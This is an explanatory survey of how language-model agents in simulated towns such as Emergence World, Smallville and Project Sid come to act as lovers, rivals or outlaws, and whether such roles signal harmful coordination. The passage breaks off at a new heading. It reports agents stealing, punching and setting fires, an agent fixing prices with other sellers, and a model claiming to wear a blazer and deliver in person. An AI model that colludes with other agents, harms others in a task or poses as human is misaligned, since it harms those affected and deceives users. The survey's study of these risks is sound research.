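# Narrative roles among language-model agents in open worlds: lovers, outlaws, rivals, and the link to harmful coordination

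## Background: how a language model comes to play a character among others

A language-model agent is a program that runs in a loop around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads a description of a situation, calls software tools to act, and keeps written memories. Since 2023, researchers have put groups of these agents into simulated towns and let them run for days, and lately for weeks. Such a town is an open world, meaning a shared, lasting environment with many possible actions and no single task or end state. Some of the agents come to treat one another as lovers, rivals, enemies or accomplices. These are narrative roles, each defined by a relation to another agent and the course of events that people expect to go with it.

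The case that drew the most attention is Emergence World, a fifteen-day experiment that the company Emergence AI published in May 2026. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that two of the agents, Mira and Flora, "fell in love with each other". Other agents stole, fought and set fire to buildings. The meaning of "fell in love" here depends on how a program that predicts text comes to have a name, a job and a partner.

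### From predicting text to playing the Assistant

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this distribution as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ are the tokens so far. A surrounding program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose.

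In pre-training, developers adjust the model's parameters over a vast body of books, articles and conversations until its probabilities fit what people wrote. The resulting base model has no fixed character. It will continue a political speech or a quarrel on a web forum in whatever voice the text so far suggests.

To predict stories well, a language model needs some grasp of the people in them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story that a base model completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has been after the same job for months without telling her, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. The paper compares the base model to an author who works out each character's psychology, and calls the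 characters personas.

In post-training, developers feed the base model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its parameters so that the Assistant's lines become more helpful, accurate and harmless. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the usual methods are fine-tuning on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and training against a written specification of good conduct. This produces a helpful default character called the Assistant persona. According to Marks and colleagues, a person who chats with Claude is mostly interacting with this character, while the underlying model is still predicting what the character would say.

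The Assistant is a special case among the characters a model can play. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing a text, and that this ability belongs largely to the Assistant character. But Lu and colleagues examined the internals of three post-trained models and concluded that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its Assistant persona.

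People who build on a model usually make use of that looseness through a system prompt, a text placed ahead of everything else the model reads. It can contain instructions, background facts or a description of someone to be. Lu and colleagues used system prompts to ask for 275 different roles, among them a gamer, an oracle and a hive. In some answers the model took on the role entirely. In others it still described itself as an AI but adopted a few traits of the role, or it declined the role altogether. Because a model may not fully adopt the role it is given, *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the persona a prompt requests from the persona the model's behaviour expresses. The distinction also matters in simulated towns, where an agent assigned the persona of a sober analyst may express a different one ten days later.

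### One turn in a simulated town

Two further mechanisms turn a character in a conversation into a resident of a town. One is the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to while it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, compares it to a working memory. The window includes the system prompt, all earlier messages, the descriptions of available tools and the results those tools return. In mid-2026, the largest windows of Anthropic's models held a million tokens, but accuracy and recall get worse as a window fills. The model can't use anything outside the window unless training stored it in the parameters. An agent that has to run for two weeks therefore needs a separate store of text and a rule for choosing what to put back in the window.

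A model also needs tool calls to act, because it produces only text. On its own, it can describe sending an email but cannot send one. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains the process. The builder gives the model a list of operations and the format for requesting each one. The model writes a request in that format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then reads the result and writes the next request, in a cycle called the agent loop.

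*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) includes the template of its agents' system prompt, so a reader can follow a turn, say Flora's, from start to finish.

Before the model runs, software builds a fresh system prompt from a database that holds the state of the world. The prompt opens with Flora's name and a statement that she is an AI agent in a civilisation of agents. It then gives the time, the weather, the landmarks and the other residents' locations. Next, it gives her profession (she is the town's resource strategist), a paragraph on what the job involves, a list of personality traits and the name of the model that runs her. The following section lists her relationships, sorted from close bonds to tensions. Each entry gives the other agent's name, the type of relation, a level of trust, a tone, a count of past interactions and a stated reason. Her numbered memories come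 next, with summaries of older events and conversations, and a short list of core beliefs under the heading of her "soul". Her needs, scored from 0 to 100, and her balance of the local currency appear further down. If the software has not yet summarised recent conversations, it adds them as separate messages.

The model reads all this and writes a tool call. It can choose from more than 120 tools, including ones for walking, talking, voting, publishing, hugging and punching. Only tool calls have any effect, since the software discards any closing remarks the model writes. Many calls have conditions that the software checks. For example, a hug requires both agents to be in the same place, so Flora's attempt to hug Mira fails if Mira is across town, whatever Flora's model has written. If a call succeeds, the software returns the result and the model writes another call. The turn ends with a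 special call that records a mood in two or three words, such as "quietly content", the template's example.

The tool on the list most relevant to love affairs takes the name of another agent and one of twenty relation types, including collaborator, rival, best friend and romantic partner. When Flora's model calls it with Mira's name and "romantic partner", the software saves that label in the database. The next time the software assembles Flora's prompt, the section on relationships lists Mira with that label. The model then predicts what an agent with a romantic partner would do, its tool calls produce new events, and some of those events appear in later prompts as memories.

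So a romance can grow without any change to the model. The text in the database is what changes between the first day and the fifteenth. Mira and Flora both ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the same model wrote both sides of the affair from two different prompts.

The general design is older than Emergence World. Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) describes a simulated town in which researchers gave 25 agents short biographies and a memory that shaped their later plans. Within two simulated days, one agent had asked another on a date.

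### The role-play account

Shanahan and colleagues proposed a way to describe such conduct without clumsy technical paraphrase or the claim that a machine has feelings. They start from the fact that a language model predicts how a text will continue. A prompt describes a character and gives some sample lines. If the model has learned well from human text, the most plausible continuation is something such a character would say. The agent is then playing a role, in the sense that its output fits the character. As the conversation goes on, new text extends or overwrites the original description, and the role changes with it. The model learns familiar characters from the novels, screenplays, biographies and transcripts in its training data. Love triangles are common in these texts, so with a suitable prompt an agent will start to play the rejected lover.

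On this reading, "Flora fell in love with Mira" is a statement about a character, and it can be true in the way a statement about someone in a novel can be true. It summarises what Flora's model wrote to Mira, which tools it called and which label it chose, but leaves open whether the model felt anything.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, but they point out a flaw in the comparison. An actor has studied one part in advance, whereas a model starts with many possible characters, which the growing text gradually narrows down. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot is asked to think of an object, answers questions about it, and then reveals it. If it generates the final reply a second time, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one. They add in a footnote that an agent can fix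 its choice by writing the object down. A relationship label fixed Flora's attachment in the same way, so another run of the same turn was less likely to dissolve it. Agents in a town with a database are therefore more committed to their parts than the chatbots for which the account was written.

Shanahan and colleagues limited this account to base models and thought the effect of further training was unclear. Marks and colleagues extended it to current, post-trained models. They found it useful for prediction but did not know how complete it was, and they left open the possibility that a model pursues goals that belong to none of its characters.

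In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen historical characters, including Darwin, and tested whether its internal representation of truth changed along with its words. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and separate statements it represents as true from those it represents as false. With a system prompt, the model took on the assigned identity in every trial, but what it represented as true changed little. Falsehoods the character would have believed scored somewhat higher than comparable falsehoods the character would have rejected. Training can change these representations more. On a scale where 0 marks the model's false statements and 1 its true ones, emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, moved falsehoods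 about historical evils by 0.28, while fine-tuning on in-character answers moved the relevant falsehoods by only 0.05.

The residents of Emergence World got their characters from prompts, so the shallow result fits them better, but still not closely. The experiment concerned beliefs about the world in short exchanges, and attachments that build up over two weeks of stored memories may work differently. Sturgeon and colleagues also grant that their probes may detect something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth itself.

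For feelings, as opposed to beliefs, "merely playing a role" is an overstatement. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent particular emotions and influence what the model does. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. Artificially strengthening the pattern for "blissful" on an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, while strengthening the pattern for "hostile" lowered it by 303. The researchers stress that none of this implies felt emotion. They also did not find a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although the model can recover one by looking back over earlier text. If Gemini works similarly, which the study did not test,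 a concept of love may well have helped steer Mira and Flora from moment to moment, while the continuity of the affair came from the written record.

Shanahan and colleagues expected that an agent whose prompt identifies it as a language model would not play a human being, but later models have not always behaved this way. Marks and colleagues mention that a Claude model running a vending-machine business promised a customer delivery "in person" and described its navy blue blazer and red tie. Flora's prompt identifies her as an AI and names her model, but this evidently did not prevent a romance that followed the human pattern.

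The main reservation about the role-play account is that it can offer false reassurance. Shanahan and colleagues raised this in 2023, when most agents could only talk. They argued that once an agent can send email or move money, the actions of the character it plays have real consequences, and someone who has lost money to a swindler is little comforted to learn that the swindler was a role. The software that executes a tool call checks the form of the request and any conditions the builder has set, so it will run a valid call even if the character behind it is fictional. In Emergence World, a call to the arson tool closes a simulated building for four hours. If the agents were given tools that act outside the simulation, the same loop would have effects there too.

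### Why the roles arise, and whether they foretell harm

Agents may take on such roles because the prompt and tools encourage it, or because the models learned the roles from stories in their training data. Agents may also draw one another into roles, or drift away from an assigned character as the days pass. Any of these could lead to the same reported behavior, but each would call for a different remedy.

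The other question is whether such a role is a warning of harmful coordination, in which two or more agents act jointly, each relying on the other, in a way that harms others or breaks their rules. Many observers took Emergence World as such a warning. The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has a machine-written summary that links the arson, theft and violence to the risks of deploying autonomous AI in real settings. But inferring joint harm from a role requires a separate argument. An agent can be labelled a lover or rival for a fortnight without harming anyone, and agents can conspire without being cast as lovers or outlaws. Marks and colleagues, for example, cite a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with other sellers.

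## What counts as a narrative role, and how to tell that an agent has taken one

In papers on language-model agents, "role" usually means a job. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts open-ended simulations "without prior role assignment", where researchers watch what structure emerges, with systems in which designers give every agent a role and a protocol. Emergence World falls somewhere between the two. Akkil and colleagues gave each of the ten agents in a world an occupation, but they assigned no agent to be a lover or an enemy, and they started every world with empty memories and neutral relations.

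A narrative role has three parts: a relation to a particular other agent, an expected course of events, and conduct that fits it. Psychologists call the expected course of events a script. Someone who walks into a restaurant expects to order, eat and pay, and a reader who learns that two characters are rivals expects a contest and a winner. The agent must also act toward the other in ways that fit the script and that it does not show toward everyone. For example, an agent has taken the role of a rival if it calls another agent its rival, writes in its diary that it must not lose the next vote to her, and then campaigns against her proposals while ignoring similar ones from other residents.

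"Expected" here refers to what the agent writes in plans, diary entries and messages when it predicts something about the other agent or demands something of it. The term implies nothing about feelings, as in the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues.

A role can be one-sided, as the rejected lover's always is. The outlaw is harder to fit to the definition, because an outlaw's counterpart is usually a whole town. The definition still works if particular agents are the counterparts, such as a victim who wants repayment or an accomplice who helps hide the money. An agent that keeps stealing but has no such counterpart has not taken the outlaw role.

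### Jobs, traits, alliances and moods

Of the things that resemble a narrative role, occupation is the easiest to confuse with one, because the job descriptions in Emergence World are dramatic. Flora, the resource strategist, is to use resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". Anchor, the conflict mediator, is to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. But neither description names a particular agent. An enemy is a particular agent, so Anchor is just doing its job if it confronts whichever agent happens to agree too easily.

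The same goes for personality traits. A hot-tempered agent is hot-tempered with everybody, and some evidence suggests that traits are a poor guide to which agents become attached to each other. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran one simulated world ten times from the same starting point. Its fifty agents had personas and memories but no task, and they could post publicly, send private messages or join group workspaces. The researchers called two agents a "sustained dyad" if they were in contact for at least seven consecutive hourly windows. Distances between agents' scores on personality inventories did not predict which pairs became sustained dyads, and similarity between their written personas showed only a weak trend.

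The emotions and traits that two agents expressed when they first met helped predict whether they would become a sustained dyad. The researchers used probes on the model's internal activity to score both in each agent's messages during the pair's first two hours. Pairs whose emotions were aligned and unusually strong became sustained dyads at 1.24 times the ordinary rate, and pairs whose traits were aligned and unusually strong did so at 1.30 times that rate. Some of the misaligned groups had rates only 0.69 and 0.59 times the ordinary one.

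A passing tone of voice can come before a lasting tie, but it is a different thing. The ordinary rate was 4.2%, and even the most promising openings raised it only to a little over 5%. In Emergence World, too, an agent can flirt with a neighbour and never return to the subject. The tool catalogue lists no side effect for flirting, so later prompts will not contain the moment unless the agent or the software writes it into a memory.

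Alliances of interest are harder to distinguish from roles, because allies do have a particular partner and expect something from them. In the world whose agents all ran on Grok, Flora and Genome each promised to vote for the other's proposal, and both did so without any credits changing hands. The bargain was complete once both had voted, and either agent could have made it with anyone else who had a vote to offer. A lover or a sworn enemy can't be replaced in this way, so a useful test is whether another agent with the same vote, skill or money would do equally well as the partner. If so, interest is enough to explain the conduct.

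Finally, a relationship label is a database entry whose meaning depends on who assigns it. In Emergence World, the agent's model chooses the label through a tool call, so "romantic_partner" is one agent's own declaration. Aivilization's *Friend System*, the documentation of another simulated world, describes software that keeps an intimacy value for every pair of agents and sorts pairs into levels from "Mortal Enemies" to close friends. An AI judge then assigns special types such as lover, ex or rival, based on its reading of the relationship. In both worlds, an agent has taken the role only if its conduct matches the label.

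### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent labels another "romantic_partner" on the second day but never seeks her out, mentions her or does anything for her. On the definition above, he has not taken the role of a lover, because there is a relation but no expectation or conduct. Labels are also directed, so she may label him "collaborator" or not label him at all. His label still appears in his prompt every turn, so he may take the role in the second week even after ignoring it for the first.

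The logs of the Grok world contain something close to a case of two agents that fight and never label each other. At 18:25 on the first day, Blackbox punched Anchor and said, "Pay for that." Anchor hit back within the minute, asking, "Back for more?" About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora with a "town-wide conflict bounty". Akkil and colleagues report that such chains of retaliation continued for the whole life of the world, about four days.

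Two agents that behaved this way for days would be enemies, regardless of what the database recorded. Their words refer to earlier blows and promise more, which shows expectation, and the blows themselves are conduct. The claim could still fail if the two weren't aiming at each other in particular. Five agents had committed violations by the end of that first day, and Anchor's job was to stir up conflict. If Blackbox and Anchor hit everyone within reach at about the same rate, they were part of a general brawl and had no special enmity. Someone could settle this from the logs, but only by comparing the number of blows between the pair with the number each dealt to others.

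The joint research programme is harder to classify. Kade and Lovely were the only two agents running on Claude in the mixed world. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical post on 2,110 logged tool calls, with four predictions to be scored later. The post cited four earlier papers from inside the world, including one by Kade. Akkil and colleagues describe the result as "a self-organized two-agent research program". Kade and Lovely also wrote a joint letter welcoming a new resident who never arrived.

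Kade and Lovely have a real partnership, but the case for a narrative role looks thin. Kade's job description calls for publishing every result, Lovely's calls for documenting what happened and why it mattered, and the prompt describes scientific exploration to every agent as the richest calling in the world. Two agents that follow those instructions will eventually cite each other. One citation in four is also weak evidence of attachment. The case would be stronger if Lovely had turned down a better-placed co-author to keep working with Kade, or had written that Kade would be letting her down by stopping. As things stand, "collaborators" describes them adequately.

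The last case is an agent that only a newspaper calls an outlaw. In Emergence World, a system-level model that the residents cannot see writes a newspaper edition about the previous day's events. If it reports a single theft and calls the thief an outlaw, it has written a story with an outlaw in it, but the thief may go on behaving as before. The published prompt template has no section for the newspaper, so the thief's model may never receive the word "outlaw".

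This changes if the residents start using the description. One of them might cite the article and refuse to trade with the thief, or the thief might begin signing its posts as the outlaw of the town. Either would create a relation and an expectation, which can then influence conduct. Until then, the agent only has a reputation with the paper's readers, who may all be human. Headlines that outside journalists write about a simulation likewise only give an agent a reputation with readers.

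### Counting labels in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues did not try to count roles. They counted labels, and they summarised them with three numbers for each world.

The tool for labelling creates a directed link, so Flora's label for Mira and Mira's label for Flora are separate. Ten agents can each label nine others, which makes 90 possible links. "Bonds" is the share of those 90 that any agent ever declared. "Richness" is the share of the 20 available types that agents used. The third number, Simpson's $D$, comes from ecology, where it measures the diversity of species in a place:

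$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of links of type $i$. Suppose a world has ten links, of which five are collaborator, three rival and two romantic partner. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their squares sum to $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$, so $D = 1 - 0.38 = 0.62$. If someone picks one of the ten links at random, puts it back and picks again, there is a 62% chance that the two picks have different types. $D$ is zero when every link in a world has the same type.

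The table gives the published scores for four of the worlds. The counts of pairs and types follow from the published fractions. The last column gives $1 - 1/k$, the highest $D$ that a world with $k$ types could reach.

| World | Bonds | Richness | Simpson's $D$ | Highest possible $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.48 (43 of 90 pairs) | 0.45 (9 of 20 types) | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Mixed | 0.38 (34 pairs) | 0.60 (12 types) | 0.81 | 0.92 |
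| Claude | 0.36 (32 pairs) | 0.25 (5 types) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.01 (1 pair) | 0.05 (1 type) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers suggest rough thresholds: Bonds above 0.40 for a well-connected society, Richness above 0.50 for a varied vocabulary of relations, and $D$ above 0.75 for a fairly even spread. By these thresholds, only the Gemini world was well connected, and only the mixed world had a varied vocabulary or a fairly even spread.

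The three measures are also not quite orthogonal, although the paper calls them that. As the last column shows, $D$ depends on how many types a world uses as well as on how evenly it uses them. A world with four types can't score above 0.75, even if it uses them equally. Dividing each score by its maximum gives about 0.81 for Claude and 0.77 for Gemini, so the Claude agents spread their labels slightly more evenly over the few types they used, although their raw $D$ is lower.

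Small differences in the scores deserve little weight, because the scores describe one run per world and the researchers say that specific values varied between runs. For example, the gap in Bonds between the Claude world and the mixed world is two pairs.

The numbers have other problems as a count of lovers and rivals. Bonds includes every pair ever declared, so a link that lasted an afternoon counts as much as one that lasted two weeks. Only three agents in the mixed world survived to the end. Three agents can have at most six directed links among themselves, so at least 28 of that world's 34 links involved an agent that died. Richness is even more sensitive to a single act. Akkil and colleagues counted a tool as adopted only if three or more agents used it, but they set no such threshold for relation types. The agent in the first hard case, who labelled a partner once and forgot her, could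 therefore raise Richness by a full step of 0.05 on his own.

The measures also do not reflect what the types mean. If five links in the worked example were romantic partner, three were rival and two were collaborator, $D$ would still be 0.62, although the town would be very different. High Bonds do not indicate harmony either. The Gemini world had the densest network, and its count of recorded crimes was still rising at the end of the run.

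The database holds some richer material, such as the stated reason beside each label, which might contain an expectation. The three scores use none of this material. The reason may not be the agent's own view, since the tool call contains only the other agent's identity and a type. Anyone using the reason as evidence would first have to find out which part of the software wrote it.

### What evidence is enough

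Asking an agent what it thinks of another agent may not reveal the role it has taken, because agents often act differently from what they say. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) tested this with the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another, who then decides how much to give back. It compared models' predictions of how a character would behave with the models' own behavior when playing that character. The two differed systematically, both for individual characters and across whole populations, even when the predictions were plausible.

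In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in fiction. They stopped forty stories partway through and had language models play the characters from there. At five points they interviewed each character about its knowledge, its traits and its relationships with the others. Average scores for the answers were between 87 and 96 out of 100, but a character's score did not predict how much its persona changed its choices. An agent can accurately describe its love for another character and still act as the model would have acted without the persona.

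Conduct has the opposite weakness, because it can show that two agents have an unusual relationship but not what kind. Alisch and colleagues identify sustained dyads by contact alone, which makes them hard to fake. From one hour to the next, a pair that had recently begun talking had a 56% chance of falling silent, and a silent pair had only about a 1% chance of resuming, so two agents that keep talking are clearly doing something unusual. But lovers, rivals, or two agents arguing about a budget could all exchange messages for seven hours.

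A reasonable standard would therefore require three kinds of evidence for a claim such as "Flora loves Mira": a label, repeated references to Mira in Flora's memory or diary, and a change in how Flora acts toward Mira.

The label specifies the relation and gives it a date. When there is no label, as in the fight between Blackbox and Anchor, a plain statement in the agent's own words can take its place. Otherwise the standard would exclude enemies who never used the tool.

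The references should come from writing that the agent chose to do. Emergence World records events in each agent's episodic memory automatically, so a mention there shows only that something happened. Diary entries and long-term memories are better evidence because the model had to decide to write them. The references should also come from different days and bear on the future, as a promise, a fear or a debt does. A diary entry that says only "Mira is my romantic partner" may be copied from the prompt, which contains the same words.

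An agent's memories are useful as a record, but they may also change how it behaves. Alisch and colleagues took the memories of an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and gave them to twenty agents with ordinary personas. Across the twenty, answers on a set of personality measures moved about 60% of the way toward the donor's. All twenty received memories from the same extreme donor, and the study did not test attachments. Still, if memories can change an agent's general manner that much, a page of memories about one neighbour could well change how the agent treats her.

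Changed conduct is the hardest part to establish, because it means comparing how the agent treats the other with both how it treated that agent before the label and how it treats everyone else in the same period. Neighbours meet more often and so will exchange more hugs and punches, so a fair comparison counts these acts per meeting. Some acts are also stronger evidence than others. All agents read in their prompt that hugging and kissing will raise their Influence score, which gives them a reason to hug agents they care nothing about. Repeatedly giving credits to one other agent is much stronger evidence of a bond, because an agent starts with three, needs them to recharge its energy, and dies if its energy runs out.

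Even then, the label might have no effect, and the agent might be doing what its job or its model would have led it to do anyway. A method from Zhang and colleagues could be adapted to check this. At each important choice, they removed the character's persona, kept its name, location and factual memories, and ran the model again to see whether the choice changed. Akkil and colleagues published enough for a reader to rebuild any agent's prompt at any turn. A researcher could therefore take a turn in which an agent gives its partner credits and run it many times with and without the partner's entry in the list of relationships. If the gifts continue at the same rate without the entry, the label did not produce them. The agent's memories of the partner might still be responsible, so a second set of runs would have to remove those as well. These tests require Google, Anthropic and the other vendors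 to keep the original models available, which Akkil and colleagues note they may not do.

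## Simulated towns and societies since 2023

Researchers simulated societies long before language models existed. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Axelrod, who showed in 1986 that norms can arise among self-interested agents, and Steels, who showed in 1995 that agents meeting in pairs can settle on a shared vocabulary without a central authority. Those agents followed hand-coded rules and had no knowledge of the world. A language model has already learned about marriages, guilds and churches before a simulation starts, and the designers usually give it further information. So for each simulation it matters which relations formed, how long they took to form, and what the designers had already written.

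### Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game The Sims, with a café, a bar, a college and 25 residents. All the residents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and each began with a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacist who lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy, thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man, and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. The software stored each of these facts as a memory, so the residents started with marriages, friendships and opinions of their neighbours.

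Two days of events would not fit in the model's context window, so the researchers designed a memory system that selects which ones to include. Its core is the memory stream, a list of entries in plain English, each marked with the times it was created and last retrieved. Most entries are observations, such as "the refrigerator is empty". Before an agent acts, the software scores every entry on three qualities.

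Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for each simulated hour since the last retrieval, so an entry that nothing has called up for a day keeps about 89% of its value. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the entry is created. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. The software turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It then rescales each quality to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

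$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt, as many as will fit.

The importance rating happens to favour love stories. Its prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. If an agent's ratings span the whole scale, that gap adds two thirds of a point to a retrieval score that cannot exceed three. A memory of asking someone out is therefore much more likely than a memory of cleaning a room to be included in a later prompt.

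Reflection adds more general conclusions to the stream. When the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software shows the model the latest 100 entries and asks which questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to those questions, asks the model for conclusions, and stores the conclusions as new entries. Asked to pick one acquaintance to spend an hour with, a student named Klaus Mueller chose his dormitory neighbour Wolfgang when he had only observations to go on, because he passed Wolfgang most often. He chose Maria, who shared his devotion to research, when he also had reflections.

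Planning keeps an agent's day coherent. The model drafts five to eight blocks of activity, then splits them into hours and then into steps of five to fifteen minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and at one. An agent can depart from its plan when it notices something. If it notices another resident, the software first searches the agent's memory for the relationship between the two and adds what it finds to the prompt, so relationships come up at nearly every encounter.

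The best-known result involves a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold it at the café, and at first no other agent knew about it. After two simulated days, 12 of the other 24 agents had heard about the party from her or from each other, and five of them came. Of the seven who didn't, three cited conflicting commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

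Maria came with Klaus, whom she had asked the night before, and Stanford HAI publicised their date. The model generated the invitation, but the designers had written Maria's crush on Klaus into her starting description.

The acquaintances owed less to the designers. Park and colleagues asked every agent whether it knew of each of the others, at the start and at the end, and counted a pair if both said yes. Network density is the share of possible pairs that exist:

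$$\eta = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of agents and $|E|$ the number of acquainted pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to 222 of the 300 possible among 25 agents. The researchers checked the agents' answers against their memory streams and found that only 6 of 453 were invented. Still, two agents only had to "know of" each other to count as acquainted. Sam and Latoya became acquaintances, and perhaps began a friendship, when Sam met her in the park, learned that she was working on a photography project, and asked about it the next time they met.

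The agents in Smallville were unlikely to become enemies. Park and colleagues found them too polite and cooperative, and suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Mei greeted her own husband formally. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and later said she was very interested in literature. Tom did tell Isabella that he disliked Sam, who was running for mayor, but most conversations were agreeable. The lack of feuds may therefore be due more to gpt-3.5-turbo than to how agents in towns generally behave.

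It also matters that Park and colleagues wanted believable characters. They had 100 people rank agents' interview answers by believability. The full architecture ranked above versions with parts of the memory removed and above crowd workers who answered in character. A town that passes this test resembles a story about people, as its designers intended.

Later towns have kept the practice of writing agents' relationships in advance. In *GOD* (2026), each resident of a simulated place called Pixel Town has a profile that lists its relationships, worries and quirks. The prompt in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) gives each agent a table of allies, neutral agents and adversaries from which to choose whom to "target or engage" next, so rivalry in such a society comes partly from the prompt.

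### Project Sid

*TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a later and more open simulation, criticizes Smallville for its fixed roles and largely static world. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), from the company Altera, had already used a livelier setting, the game Minecraft, where players gather materials, make tools and talk. The agents ran on GPT-4o. Each had ten modules working at the same time, with a central controller that kept its words consistent with its actions. One module interpreted the behaviour of other agents. The agents were modest players by later standards. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes how Google's agents finished the game.

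The experiment closest to a study of relationships put fifty agents with different personalities together for just over four hours, or twelve days of game time. The agents chose whom to interact with. Each wrote summaries of the others, which a language model scored from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). Feelings were mostly mutual, though an agent could like another that did not like it back. Fewer agents formed ties with introverted agents.

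Ahn and colleagues then scored each agent's likeability from its written traits and compared the score with how much the other agents liked it. Among agents that at least five others had formed a view of, the correlation was 0.81. A one-point rise in written likeability went with a rise of about 0.37 points in the liking an agent received, but only 0.16 when the researchers removed the social modules. So the agents could tell pleasant characters from unpleasant ones, but the designers had decided which characters were pleasant. The liking scale went up to love, but the paper describes no couples.

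To study occupations, the researchers ran villages of thirty agents for twenty minutes. All thirty had the same traits and the same goal, to survive together and create an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, an agent read what the others were doing and could choose a new subgoal. GPT-4o later assigned a job title to each group of five subgoals. Farmers, miners, guards, engineers and blacksmiths appeared, and most agents kept their occupation. Their actions matched their occupations; farmers, for example, collected seeds and prepared land. Agents without the social modules chose similar work and did not stick to it, so seeing what their neighbours were doing evidently mattered.

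The agents' own contribution to this division of labour was mainly deciding who did what. Nobody told a particular agent to farm, but when the researchers changed only the village's goal, the occupations changed as well. A military society produced scouts and strategists, and an artistic one produced curators and collectors. When agents chose subgoals, the researchers also prompted them to keep their current one unless they had none or had already achieved it, which accounts for at least part of the occupations' persistence.

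The designers played an even larger part in the religion. In a single two-and-a-half-hour run with 500 agents, the researchers made twenty agents priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, and described them as determined to convert as many others as possible. The number of converts was still growing after two hours, and the faith reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

However, a "direct convert" was any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and an "indirect convert" was one that said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that declined to become a Pastafarian would have counted permanently as a direct convert. The experiment therefore shows that a topic spreads when twenty agents are told to spread it. Topics that became popular without being assigned are better evidence that agents develop common interests. For example, agents in Woodhaven talked a lot about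 ecology, and those in Clearwater about pranks.

Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that their simulation could not show institutions such as democracies and currencies arising from nothing, because the models had learned from a world that already has them. The same limit applies to churches and courtship.

### Societies without a script

Some later researchers, including Alisch and colleagues, gave their agents no goal. In the Alisch study, almost all of the fifty agents were in touch with others during the first hours. After 65 hours, contact in each of the ten worlds had narrowed to a few lasting pairs. A pair that had reached this stage had about an 81% chance of still being in it an hour later.

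Some pairs of agents formed in several worlds, more often than chance or the individual agents' sociability would predict. No other simulation in this survey tested whether a particular friendship would form again. The result held only in the main configuration, which used the model Qwen3.5-122B and one set of personas. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air kept more lasting partners than the Qwen agents did, so the model also affects how attached a population becomes.

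*OpenLife* (2026) gave six agents limited funds to keep themselves running, rather than a town to live in. The agents shifted from writing in quantity to writing what only they could produce, and from broadcasting to building relationships. One of them, Sami, devised a "proof of life" that the others adopted. It included signatures from established agents confirming that a peer was still the same individual. Any established agent could have signed, so by the test of whether another partner would do equally well, this was an alliance of interest. The agents also made things that nobody had assigned, including more than a thousand pieces of music and a book that found a buyer.

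### Moltbook and the problem of authorship

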